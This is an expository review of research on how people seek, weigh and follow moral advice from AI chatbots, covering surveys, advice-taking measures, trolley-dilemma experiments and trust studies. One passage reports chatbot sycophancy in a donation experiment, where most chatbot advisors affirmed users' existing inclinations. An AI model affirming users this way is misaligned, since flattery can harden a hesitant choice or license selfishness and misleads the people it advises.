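# How people weigh and defer to AI moral advice under pressure

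## Moral advice from AI and how advice taking is measured

Moral advice from AI is guidance from an AI system, usually a chatbot, about what a person ought to do. Most requests for it are ordinary. For example, a man whose father can no longer live safely alone might ask a chatbot whether it would be wrong to choose a care home instead of giving up work to look after him. The chatbot may set out considerations on both sides or recommend one option. Its reply may change the man's decision, make him more certain of it or make no difference.

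Researchers in psychology, economics and philosophy study how far such advice moves people and when people do well to follow it. They are often interested in decisions under pressure, meaning any condition that makes it harder for people to judge for themselves or gives them more to lose by doing so. The care-home decision could involve every kind of pressure relevant here. The care home may want an answer by tomorrow, which leaves little time. The son may be tired and juggling other problems, and this mental load leaves him less attention for the question. The stakes are high because a bad fall at home could kill his father. He faces uncertainty because nobody can tell him how well his father would settle. He also faces temptation, since one of the options lets him keep his salary.

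### How many people ask, and how many follow

Pollsters mostly ask about personal advice or emotional support, which can include moral questions along with much else. In Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025), 18% of 2,189 online British adults aged 16 to 75 said they had at some point used AI for advice about personal problems or issues. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) report that about 68% of the 2,002 UK adults surveyed used a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) at least once a week. Of these weekly users, 31% turned to it at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. They make up roughly a fifth of the whole sample, close to the Ipsos result.

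Enock and Margetts also asked about deep and meaningful conversations with chatbots, with examples that included exchanging thoughts about religion, morality, politics and music. About a quarter of weekly users (24.9%) said they had such conversations at least occasionally. Because the question covered more than morality, this figure is at best an upper limit on the share who discuss right and wrong in this way.

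Surveys report higher numbers when they ask about broader categories of AI use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In the United States, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found in May 2026 that 27% of internet-using adults used AI for emotional or social purposes. Of that group, 31% had used it to help with family issues, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. A February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support. Much of the gap between 27% and 10% probably comes from the wording of the questions, since "emotional or social purposes" covers more than "emotional support".

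*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies from 2025 that asked 695 US adults how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a seven-point scale from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and attended services more often also consulted chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33), and a general habit of seeking moral advice from many sources accounted for most of that link. This suggests that people more often use chatbots in addition to other advisors than because they have no one else to ask, though a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether they will later stop consulting the others.

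Asking for advice is different from following it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents. Most of them talked with a GPT-4o chatbot for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

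In the control group, whose members had chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the advice, so discussing a personal problem added about 16 percentage points. Both figures depend on participants' memory and their willingness to admit they ignored advice, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People can also truthfully answer yes to any question like "did you follow the advice?" when the advice changed nothing. The son in the care-home case could do so if he already leaned towards the home and the chatbot recommended it.

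### The judge–advisor experiment

Researchers need to know what a person thought before receiving advice to tell whether the advice influenced them or they already agreed with it. The standard method is the judge–advisor experiment, in which the person making the decision, called the judge, forms a view, receives advice and then decides alone.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, used the method for a moral decision with real money. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them how they would divide the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The steps for those who received advice were these:

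1. The judge states a first preference, which is not binding.
2. The judge discusses the decision in a live text chat, either with ChatGPT or with another participant.
3. The judge makes a final decision without the advisor, and the experimenters carry it out if the judge wins.
4. The researchers compare the final decision with the first preference and with the advice.

A third group of participants had no advisor and simply made a final decision.

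Most judge–advisor experiments have concerned quantities with a correct answer, such as a forecast. The usual measure in them is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first judgment to the advice that the final judgment covers:

**weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)**

Suppose someone plans to give £20 to charity, an advisor suggests £40, and the final donation is £26. The person moved £6 of the £20 between the plan and the advice, so the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if the person does not move, 0.5 if they settle halfway, and 1 if they adopt the advice exactly. It is negative if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it.

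If judge and advisor are equally well informed, the judge has no reason to favour either opinion, so averaging the two is a sensible policy and a natural benchmark. In practice, judges tend to revise their estimates after advice but stay too close to where they began, according to research summarised in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), including a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal. This tendency to give one's own first opinion more weight than someone else's advice is called egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasoning behind their own opinion but can only guess at the advisor's. This would also explain why they are more willing to listen to advisors who resemble them, since they assume that similar people reason in similar ways.

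It is unclear how far egocentric discounting carries over to moral advice, because the older experiments mostly used estimation, forecasting, gambling and mathematics. As Krügel and colleagues note, people resist advice more when they estimate a quantity than when they choose between options, and a moral question is usually a choice. The average weight people give to advice in estimation tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how the son will use advice about his father.

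### Why the formula fits moral questions badly

Most moral judgments have no standard unit, unlike donations, which can be measured in pounds. A researcher might ask people to rate an action from −50 (certainly wrong) to 50 (certainly right). Suppose someone starts at −20, a chatbot recommends the action, and the person ends at 1. To compute the weight the person gave the advice, the researcher must turn "do it" into a number. If it means 50, the person moved 21 points out of a possible 70, a weight of 0.30. If it means 30, the person moved 21 out of 50, a weight of 0.42. The same change of mind therefore gets a different weight depending on the number the researcher chooses. Neither weight shows that the person went from thinking the action wrong to thinking it just barely right, which may matter most.

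The formula also breaks down when the advice matches the first opinion, because the denominator is then zero. Near-matches can produce extreme weights. If the donor who planned £20 had heard a suggestion of £22 and then given £26, the weight would be 3, and a few values like that can distort an average. When people estimate quantities, exact agreement is fairly rare, so researchers can drop those cases without losing much data. With chatbots it is common because of sycophancy, an advisor's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or wants. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, 87% of the chatbot advisors affirmed what the participant was inclined to do, openly or by implication, against 47% of the human advisors. The weight of advice cannot measure the effect of such affirmation, which can matter a great deal because it can turn a hesitant inclination into a settled decision or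 give someone permission to be selfish.

Much moral advice doesn't include a specific position. An advisor may instead ask a question or point out a person whose interests the judge has overlooked. Even in the donation experiment, where the decision was an amount of money, only 63.9% of the chatbot advisors and 33.3% of the human ones suggested a figure, so the formula can't be applied to the remaining conversations.

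Even with a perfect scale, the measure would have two other limits. First, a weight of 0.3 could mean that the advisor's reasons persuaded the judge or that the judge simply took the advisor's word, which is moral deference. Second, the halfway benchmark depends on being able to tell how reliable each party is. Forecasters can eventually check their forecasts, but the care-home question has no agreed answer, so deciding whether a given weight is too high or too low requires a separate standard for how much the judge should rely on the advice.

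### Reversals, shifts and opposed advice

For these reasons, researchers who study moral advice often use other measures, frequently with two thought experiments from philosophy. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the switch case, pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto another track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Both interventions kill one person and save five, yet many people accept pulling the switch and most reject pushing the man. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their overall consequences, has reason to approve of both. A follower of Immanuel Kant objects to using the man merely as a means of stopping the trolley.

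The two cases suit experiments because participants must judge an action either appropriate or not, and thoughtful people disagree on the answer. But the cases are very different from the questions people bring to chatbots, and participants in trolley studies don't have to live with their decisions.

**Reversal rates.** The simplest substitute is the reversal rate, the share of people given contrary advice who switch their answer to a two-option question. If "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, this rate equals the average weight of advice among those people, because each has a weight of 1 if they switch and 0 if they don't.

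Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, measured advice taking in 130 people in Japan, 56 of them aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Participants rated each trolley case on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". They then received a ChatGPT-generated counterargument to the side they had taken and rated the case again. 32.31% changed sides in the switch case and 36.92% in the footbridge case.

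A reversal rate ignores how far people move. On the six-point scale, going from 3 to 4 counts as a reversal, but going from 1 to 3, which is twice as far, does not. The rate also includes people who would have changed their answer without any advice. Measuring how many would do so requires a control group that answers twice without advice, but Tamura and colleagues gave everyone a counterargument. If, for illustration, 10% of people would have switched unprompted, then about 13 of the 48 footbridge reversals would have happened without ChatGPT. People who were less confident in their first answer, or who found the question harder, changed sides more often. This could be because the counterarguments worked best on undecided people, but it is equally what one would expect if undecided people often change their answers without advice.

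**Before-and-after shifts.** Subtracting the first rating from the second measures how far a person's answer moved, which a reversal rate does not record. Tamura and colleagues also report this measure. However, a person who happens to give an extreme first rating will tend to give a more moderate second one even without advice, because of regression to the mean. When the advice always opposes the first answer, this movement towards the middle is also movement towards the advice, so ordinary inconsistency looks like persuasion. Again, a control group would show how much of the shift to discount.

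Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In the donation experiment, one person raised their planned donation by £72 after talking with a human advisor, and another cut theirs by £97. These changes largely cancel out in the average, although both conversations may have mattered.

**Groups with opposite advice.** In the third method, participants give no first judgment. Researchers randomly assign them to receive advice for or against an action, then compare the two groups' answers. The groups should differ only in the advice they receive, and random changes of mind affect both equally. Krügel and colleagues used this method with the footbridge case. Their participants read an exchange in which ChatGPT either recommended sacrificing one life to save five or advised against it. In the versions that included supporting arguments, 70% of those who read advice for the sacrifice judged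 it right to push the man, compared with 27% of those who read advice against it.

The gap of 43 percentage points equals the share of people who would go along with either recommendation minus the share of contrarians, who would do the opposite of what they read. Everyone else would either always approve of pushing or always reject it, whatever the advice. The 70% who approved in the first group are the constant approvers plus those who go along, and the 27% in the second group are the constant approvers plus the contrarians, so the constant approvers cancel out when one figure is subtracted from the other. If there were no contrarians, 43% of people would have given whichever answer ChatGPT recommended, 27% would always have approved and 30% would always have refused.

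The comparison cannot identify which individuals belong to which type, since participants did not record an opinion before reading the advice. It also cannot show how much of the effect came from each recommendation. Most people reject pushing the man when left to themselves, so the advice in favour probably had the larger effect, but the experiment had no group without advice to confirm this. Because the 43-point gap combines the effects of advice for and against pushing, comparing it with the 36.92% reversal rate for the same dilemma cannot show that one chatbot was more persuasive. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. This makes sense in a test of how advice works once people have taken it in, but the result may overstate its effect on people who skim.

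The most practical question is whether people act differently because an advisor is available, and researchers can test this by including a group that gets no advice. In the study by Maier and colleagues, which had such a group, donations averaged £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking with another person and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough to be chance. However, the people without an advisor gave only a final answer, so the study cannot show how much they would have changed their minds between a first preference and a final decision.

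### Comparing machines with human advisors

Algorithm aversion is preferring or trusting a human over an algorithm that gives advice of the same or better quality. Algorithm appreciation is giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. Krügel and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with some experiments finding aversion, some appreciation and some no difference. According to Tamura and colleagues, aversion is more likely in tasks that are open to interpretation and call on personal intuition, which seem to include most moral questions.

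A test for either tendency has to hold the advice constant and change only the label. Krügel and colleagues presented the same text to some participants as ChatGPT's and to others as the work of a "moral advisor". The label's effect is harder to isolate in real conversations because the advice also differs. In the donation experiment, the chatbot advisors wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisors 64.5.

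Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, even when other available information contradicts it. Someone can show automation bias while saying they would rather have asked a person, because the term does not depend on a comparison with a human advisor. Experimenters normally demonstrate it by planting an error that participants have the means to catch. This is straightforward with a false instrument reading. With moral advice, it works best when the error is factual, such as a chatbot telling the son that care homes never accept residents with his father's condition when the home's own brochure states that it does.

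## How far AI advice moves moral judgments

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), the researchers used three answers from each side to test whether people's judgments would follow the answer they read.

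### Opposite advice on the trolley cases

Each participant read one of the answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor", and then judged the sacrifice in the switch case or the footbridge case. The advice shifted judgments in both cases, and in the footbridge case it reversed the majority view. When the answers were attributed to ChatGPT, the difference between people who read advice for the sacrifice and those who read advice against it was 5.37 times its sampling error (z = 5.37) in the footbridge case and 3.76 times in the switch case. If the analysed participants were evenly split into groups of about 96, these values correspond to gaps of very roughly 40 and 25 percentage points.

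The label made no detectable difference in the switch case. In the footbridge case, advice from the "moral advisor" had a somewhat larger effect, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents but based these results on only the 767 (41%) who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. They had registered this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the result. As in the team's 2025 experiment, however, leaving out people who skimmed probably raises the estimate. If the advice had no effect on the other 1,084 people, a 40-point gap among those analysed would shrink to about 17 points among all participants.

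The rule could even produce a gap where the advice had no influence. Some participants may skim the advice, make up their own minds and later guess that the advice agreed with them. Only those whose advice happened to match their own view would guess correctly and stay in the sample, so they would appear to have followed it. Nobody knows how many participants behaved like this, but the risk is greater when 59% fail the questions.

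Of the analysed participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This could be accurate even if the advice produced a large gap between groups. Suppose half of people would approve of the sacrifice without advice, 70% after advice in favour and 30% after advice against. The gap would be 40 points, but the advice would have changed the answers of only 20% of each group. The other 80% would be right to say they would have made the same judgment without it.

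The participants who said they would have judged differently without advice provide better evidence that people were poor at recognising how it had affected them. If these were the people whose judgments the advice had changed, the judgments that participants said they would have made without it should not depend on which advice they read. But those judgments still differed by advice in both dilemmas and under both labels. Participants saw influence on others more readily, since only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

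### Discrediting the source

A comprehension check excluded far fewer participants from the same team's earlier work. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021) recruited 2,017 US residents for the three experiments in *Zombies in the Loop?* and analysed data from 1,593 of them. They ran the experiments in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and used a fictional algorithm.

Participants imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger. They were a recruiter who found the stranger more suitable for a job, a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, or a health official filling a place on a kidney waiting list. An advisor told them that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or unacceptable. They then marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they leaned towards the stranger, and the researchers counted any mark below 50 as a decision for the friend. The experiments differed in how they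 described the advisor:

| Advisor | Effect of the advice on the 0–100 scale | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16.0 points | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial humans | 12.8 points | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 points | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 points (not significant) | 28% | 27% |
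| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 17.5 points | 15% | 36% |

Participants ignored advice from a convicted criminal, but an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals influenced them about as much as an impartial human did. Hiding the basis of the algorithm's advice did not significantly reduce its influence either, although advice with a hidden basis had little effect in the kidney scenario.

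The comparison between the convict and the convict-modelled algorithm is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one or the other. They collected all the responses to the algorithm first and the responses to the human convict afterwards, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The scenario presented the algorithm as a tool for telling whether favouring a friend was acceptable, and some participants may also have assumed that nobody would provide such a tool unless it worked. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find choosing between friendship and duty a burden, which gives them a motive to trust an algorithm that relieves them of the choice. That motive alone cannot explain the result, because the convict's advice offered the same relief and participants disregarded it.

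Even where the advice clearly influenced judgments, the effect was moderate. With the algorithm modelled on impartial humans, changing the advice from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" raised the share of participants favouring the friend by 14 percentage points, so most would probably have decided the same way whatever the algorithm recommended. About three quarters of participants across the experiments said they would have made the same judgment without advice. With effects of this size, most of them could have been right, though the researchers take their answers as a sign of self-deception.

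### Advice based on rules and advice based on outcomes

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four studies. In the first, 1,168 participants, mostly students, faced nine dilemmas. Some read a short recommendation with reasons before each decision. ChatGPT wrote all the recommendations, but some participants believed they came from a human moral expert. Some recommendations were utilitarian and others were deontological, meaning that they appealed to duties and rules, such as a rule against killing, even when breaking the rule would have better results. Another group received no advice, so that the effects of the two kinds of advice could be separated.

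Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when labelled as coming from an AI and by 78% when labelled as coming from a human. For a typical participant and dilemma, the AI-labelled advice raised the probability of that choice from about 42% to 56%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect under either label.

In Wolff's experiment, participants' choices matched the AI's advice 55% of the time. Wolff randomised the direction of the advice, so about half the choices would have matched it if everyone had ignored it. The effect is much smaller than in the 2023 trolley experiment, probably in part because Wolff did not remove people who had failed to take in the advice. The two experiments also used different dilemmas.

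Utilitarian advice may have failed partly because many people already favored the utilitarian option. In four of the six moral dilemmas, about three quarters of people who received no advice chose it, which left few people for utilitarian advice to persuade and many for deontological advice. This can't explain the whole result, because in the other two dilemmas 61% of people who received no advice chose the deontological option, so utilitarian advice had many people to persuade.

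The remaining three dilemmas were not moral. One was a choice between a train and a bus, and it is hard to see what deontological advice on that would be. Wolff dropped one of the three from the analysis because nearly everyone gave the same answer, but kept the other two, so the overall figures include both moral and non-moral decisions.

Wolff's fourth study gives another reason to doubt that the starting distribution explains everything. As in the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, participants decided, received advice and decided again. Anyone advised against their first choice could move toward the advice, however popular that choice was. Yet in sacrificial dilemmas, opposing advice shifted utilitarian choices more than deontological ones. It may be easier to persuade people out of causing harm than into it, especially when the alternative is to do nothing.

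Wolff also suggests that giving reasons can backfire, because an argument for killing one person to save others draws attention to the killing. The first study could not test this idea because all its advice came with reasons. The 2025 footbridge experiment by Krügel's team counts against the idea, since advice to push the man appeared to sway people's judgments even when it came with supporting arguments.

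Utilitarian advice can also shift people's judgments when they have a chance to discuss it. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In one experiment, 274 Americans either discussed 20 dilemmas with one of these chatbots or answered them alone. Half of the dilemmas offered a large benefit for causing harm, and half offered too little to justify the harm on either view. People who rejected harm in both kinds of dilemma scored high on deontological inclination, while people who accepted it only for the large benefit scored high on utilitarian inclination.

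People who talked with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than people who answered alone, and those who talked with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on utilitarian inclination. They had an average of about 56 exchanges with their chatbot, whereas Wolff's participants read a few sentences per dilemma. The weak effect of utilitarian advice in Wolff's study may therefore be due more to the short written format than to utilitarian arguments in general.

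Advice also shifted choices in both directions in Wolff's second study, which used 20 everyday conflicts between altruism and self-interest and had 754 participants. Without advice, the typical probability of a selfish choice was about 37%. It fell to 31% after an AI recommended the altruistic option and rose to 50% after an AI recommended the selfish one. When Wolff presented the advice as the majority view of people who had faced the same conflict, the probability was 27% after altruistic advice and 47% after selfish advice.

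The AI's selfish recommendations changed more decisions than its altruistic ones, judging by the choices of a group that received no advice. Participants followed the altruistic advice more often, so Wolff concludes that it had the stronger influence. But most people chose the altruistic option without any advice, so many who followed the altruistic advice would have made the same choice anyway.

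### How long the influence lasts

The effect of advice matters more if it persists after someone offers a different opinion. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does with 62 US military cadets. For three months, the cadets took part in command-and-control exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped to check targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

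The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options. At one extreme, all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived, at a cost of about 6 million lives. At the other, all the civilians died and all the soldiers lived, at a cost of about 4 million. The cadets answered three times:

1. They chose an option without advice.
2. They chose again after a written recommendation from their assistant to minimise total deaths.
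3. They chose a third time after the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed it again. Although the rates for robots and humans were similar, the groups were too small to establish that the two had equal influence. A true difference of 25 percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

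About half of the 30 cadets returned to their original answer. Tossell and colleagues say the others integrated the advice into a lasting change. However, only one cadet in the whole group finished closer to the first recommendation than at the start, while 19 finished more protective of civilians. So almost all the cadets who settled on a new answer had moved past their starting point towards the second recommendation, and little of the first one's effect remained.

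These reversals do not show that influence fades with time, because the cadets gave their answers one after another in a single task. The three months of teamwork came before the advice. The second recommendation may have prevailed because it came last or because it matched what many cadets already believed about protecting civilians. Every cadet received the recommendations in the same order, so the study cannot separate these explanations. Some cadets may also have treated the advice as an instruction. One wrote, "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death" (SIEMA is the assistant's acronym).

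Lyu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots' influence lasted in a separate experiment with 124 people. Participants answered the 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two chatbots a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The rule-based chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.83 points, about one standard deviation, and 72% of the increase remained after the two weeks. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.84 points, and 81% of that increase remained.

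Repeatedly answering the dilemmas cannot explain these results, because the two groups answered them equally often and still differed after two weeks. Memory might explain part of the results, since the last test used the same 20 dilemmas and participants could have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to be consistent. Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting difference as a sign that people had internalised the chatbot's arguments, but testing this would require new dilemmas.

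The experiment also included no opposing advice during the two weeks. Its results are therefore compatible with those from the cadets, because a change of view could last for weeks unchallenged but disappear within minutes when someone disagrees. Most people who consult a chatbot about a real problem also hear from friends, relatives or colleagues, so how well the influence survives disagreement may matter more in practice than how well it lasts over time.

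### Changed answers, convictions and conduct

People can change their answer on a scale without changing what they believe. If their conviction has changed, they should still hold the new view when the advisor is gone, apply it to cases the advisor never mentioned, and be able to defend it against some opposition. Changed conduct means acting differently when the decision has consequences. The son in the care-home case might tell a researcher that choosing a care home is acceptable, still feel it would be a betrayal, and keep his father at home.

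The two studies by Krügel's team and Wolff's first two studies measured people's answers about imaginary situations immediately after they received advice. Wolff also asked participants how certain they were of their decisions, and the advice did not make them more certain in either study. The cadet study also measured answers, but its opposing recommendation gave a limited test of how firmly the cadets held them, and most of the initial changes did not last.

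Lyu and colleagues come closest to measuring conviction, because they looked for effects after two weeks and on topics that the chatbots had not discussed. In their other experiment, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies after the 20 dilemmas, on topics ranging from abortion rights to the torture of terrorists. The rule-based chatbot increased participants' deontological inclination, and this increase was associated with lower agreement with 10 of the policies and a lower intention to vote for all 11. The largest of these differences was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The increase in utilitarian inclination showed no such association. The researchers randomised the chatbots but not the inclinations, so the link between inclinations and policy views is only a correlation. They also measured intentions to vote for hypothetical laws, not actual votes.

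Unlike these experiments, the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues measured behavior. It found no reliable effect of talking with ChatGPT on the average donation.

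## Distrust of AI moral advisors and its weak link to influence

In the experiments by Krügel's team and Wolff, people followed moral advice about as readily when they believed an AI had written it as when they believed a human had. But when asked whom they trust on a moral question, or whom they would rather hear from, people usually choose the human advisor.

### Trust in artificial moral advisors

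Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 UK residents to find out how far people trust artificial moral advisors, which are AI systems that help people decide what is right. In the first study, 1,008 participants gave their own view of a dilemma and then read a recommendation with a one-sentence reason. The reasons were the same whether participants believed the recommendation came from a human expert or an AI.

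Some of the dilemmas involved killing one person as a means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find people hiding in a cellar. Others involved saving people in a way that killed one person as a side effect, such as diverting poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

Participants trusted the AI less than the human. They were also less willing to trust it on other issues, and they said they would blame someone more for following its advice. A second study with 1,030 new participants gave the same results. The test statistics imply a moderate gap in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations in both studies. With a gap that size, a random participant who judged an AI would give a higher rating than a random one who judged a human roughly two times in five. Participants tended to rate the AI above the midpoint of the trust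 scale, so few of them can have rejected it outright.

Trust also depended on what the advisor recommended. Participants trusted advisors who recommended sacrificing someone less than advisors who rejected it when the killing was the means of saving others, but more when the death was a side effect. Much of this difference came from whether participants agreed with the advice, since 70% favoured the sacrifice themselves in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42% did in the others. But among participants who agreed equally with the advice, those who had read utilitarian advice, which favoured the sacrifice, still trusted the advisor somewhat less in both kinds of dilemma.

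The second study added dilemmas in which nobody dies. In one, a woman must choose between spending a week building homes for strangers and spending it with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. Participants again trusted the utilitarian advisor less, but in these dilemmas their disagreement with the advice explained the difference. In the dilemmas about killing, a trust penalty remained after accounting for disagreement, and it was larger for human advisors than for AI ones. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore usefully raise options that a human would hesitate to mention for fear of seeming callous.

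Participants also predicted whether they would agree with the advisor on a different moral problem. The more they agreed with a human's advice, the more they expected to agree with that advisor again. Agreeing with an AI's advice did not raise this expectation, and Myers and Everett conclude that people are more likely to regard good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI.

People might expect this because they think AI is erratic, or that it consistently applies a principle they don't share. The last study tested these ideas with 377 participants, who read the recommendations of four unlabelled advisors in three versions of a dilemma about killing a colleague to stop a bomb. One advisor always recommended the killing and one never did. Another recommended it only when it would save about a thousand people rather than five. The fourth recommended it only when the person making the decision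 was a woman.

When participants were asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one that always recommended killing, about twice the share expected from guessing. This would explain why agreeing with an AI on one dilemma doesn't lead people to expect to agree with it on others. Someone who thinks an AI just adds up lives can agree with it on a dilemma about poisonous gas and still expect to disagree on one about a promise or a parent. Some people may also expect AI advice to be erratic. In an earlier study with no consistently utilitarian advisor, participants thought the erratic advisor was the most likely to be an AI.

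### Preferences before and after reading the advice

The participants in these studies read one sentence of reasoning, far less than a chatbot normally provides. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used full replies to 20 real letters from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4 wrote a competing reply to each letter after seeing one example of Appiah's style. The researchers randomly divided 642 people into three groups and showed each person five of the letters.

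| What participants saw | Question | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| The letter only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT? | 72.6% |
| The letter and both replies, with their sources | Which reply is more useful to the letter writer? | 53.2% |
| The letter and both replies, without their sources | Which reply is more useful to the letter writer? | 46.3% |

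The question changed between the two measurements, so the fall from 72.6% to 53.2% may not be entirely due to people overcoming their aversion once they saw how good the AI's advice was. A person can want to hear from a human and still admit that the chatbot gave the more useful answer, so some of the fall could have occurred even if reading the replies had changed nobody's attitude. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To separate the two effects, they would have needed another group that read both replies and then said whose advice they would want.

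The comparison between the two groups that read the replies is sound because only the labels differed. Naming the sources raised the share of choices favoring the human's reply by 6.9 percentage points, a small effect if labels are meant to make readers more cautious. Without labels, readers found Appiah's reply more useful in 46.3% of choices. Meincke and colleagues describe this as a further reduction in algorithm aversion, but people who don't know which reply came from an algorithm can't be showing aversion to it.

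Readers did respond to the content of the replies. In four of the 20 dilemmas, the AI was less popular among people who had read the replies than among people who had seen only the letter. These four letters were about less emotional subjects, such as whether to move unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the letter writers plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

An earlier pilot by the same researchers suggests that the AI's replies also do well with more demanding readers. The 187 participants included academics who study ethics and members of the clergy. Choosing between unlabelled replies, the full group preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts alone chose GPT-4's replies 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to establish a preference.

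Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025, summarised by Meincke and colleagues) found that people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of people, and that it also did better than Appiah's. Dillion's participants did not know the source of the advice, so they were judging how trustworthy the writing seemed. Participants in the other studies knew the advisor was a machine, which may explain why Myers and Everett found what looks like the opposite.

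Neither kind of rating shows what people would do. Readers of someone else's letter risk nothing by praising a reply. They may find it useful because it explains the problem well, even if they would never follow its advice. Both replies may also recommend the same action, so readers' preference for one is little evidence of how they would act.

A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found no significant preference between AI and human content when people only evaluated advice, but people who had to decide whether to accept a recommendation generally preferred the human's. This preference was weaker when the matter had little personal relevance. The high ratings AI advice gets from readers who don't know its source may therefore overstate how willing they would be to act on it in their own lives.

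### Measuring distrust and influence together

A stronger test measures trust and influence in the same people. Aydin and Malle (2024) did this in *Dissociated Responses to AI* with two legal dilemmas, whether to grant parole and whether to accept an insanity plea. In their first experiment, 196 participants rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again.

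Arguments for parole raised support by an average of 5.1 points, and arguments against it lowered support by 8.9. For the insanity plea, arguments in favour raised support by 8.8 points and arguments against lowered it by 7.3. Labelling the advisor as an AI or a human made no detectable difference to these shifts. Yet when participants rated their approval of the advisor giving this advice, the AI scored 54.1 and the human 62.0 in the parole case, a difference that was not quite significant, and 49.1 and 59.0 in the insanity plea case.

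In the second experiment, 211 people heard a human and an AI argue opposite sides of the same case. The two were again about equally persuasive, although participants approved of the human more. Participants rated them similarly on competence and reliability, giving the human 3.47 out of 5 and the AI 3.14. The gap was much wider for moral trust, which covers qualities such as integrity and benevolence. On that measure, the human scored 3.48 and the AI 2.54.

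People who trusted the AI more did not move further towards its argument. The correlations between participants' change of opinion and their approval of the AI or trust in it were between −0.10 and −0.05. The correlations for the human advisor were also close to zero, which weakens this evidence. Perhaps people weigh arguments without much regard to who makes them, or shifts of a few points may be too noisy to correlate with anything. Comparing averages avoids this problem. The AI moved opinion about as far as the human advisor did, although participants trusted it much less on moral questions.

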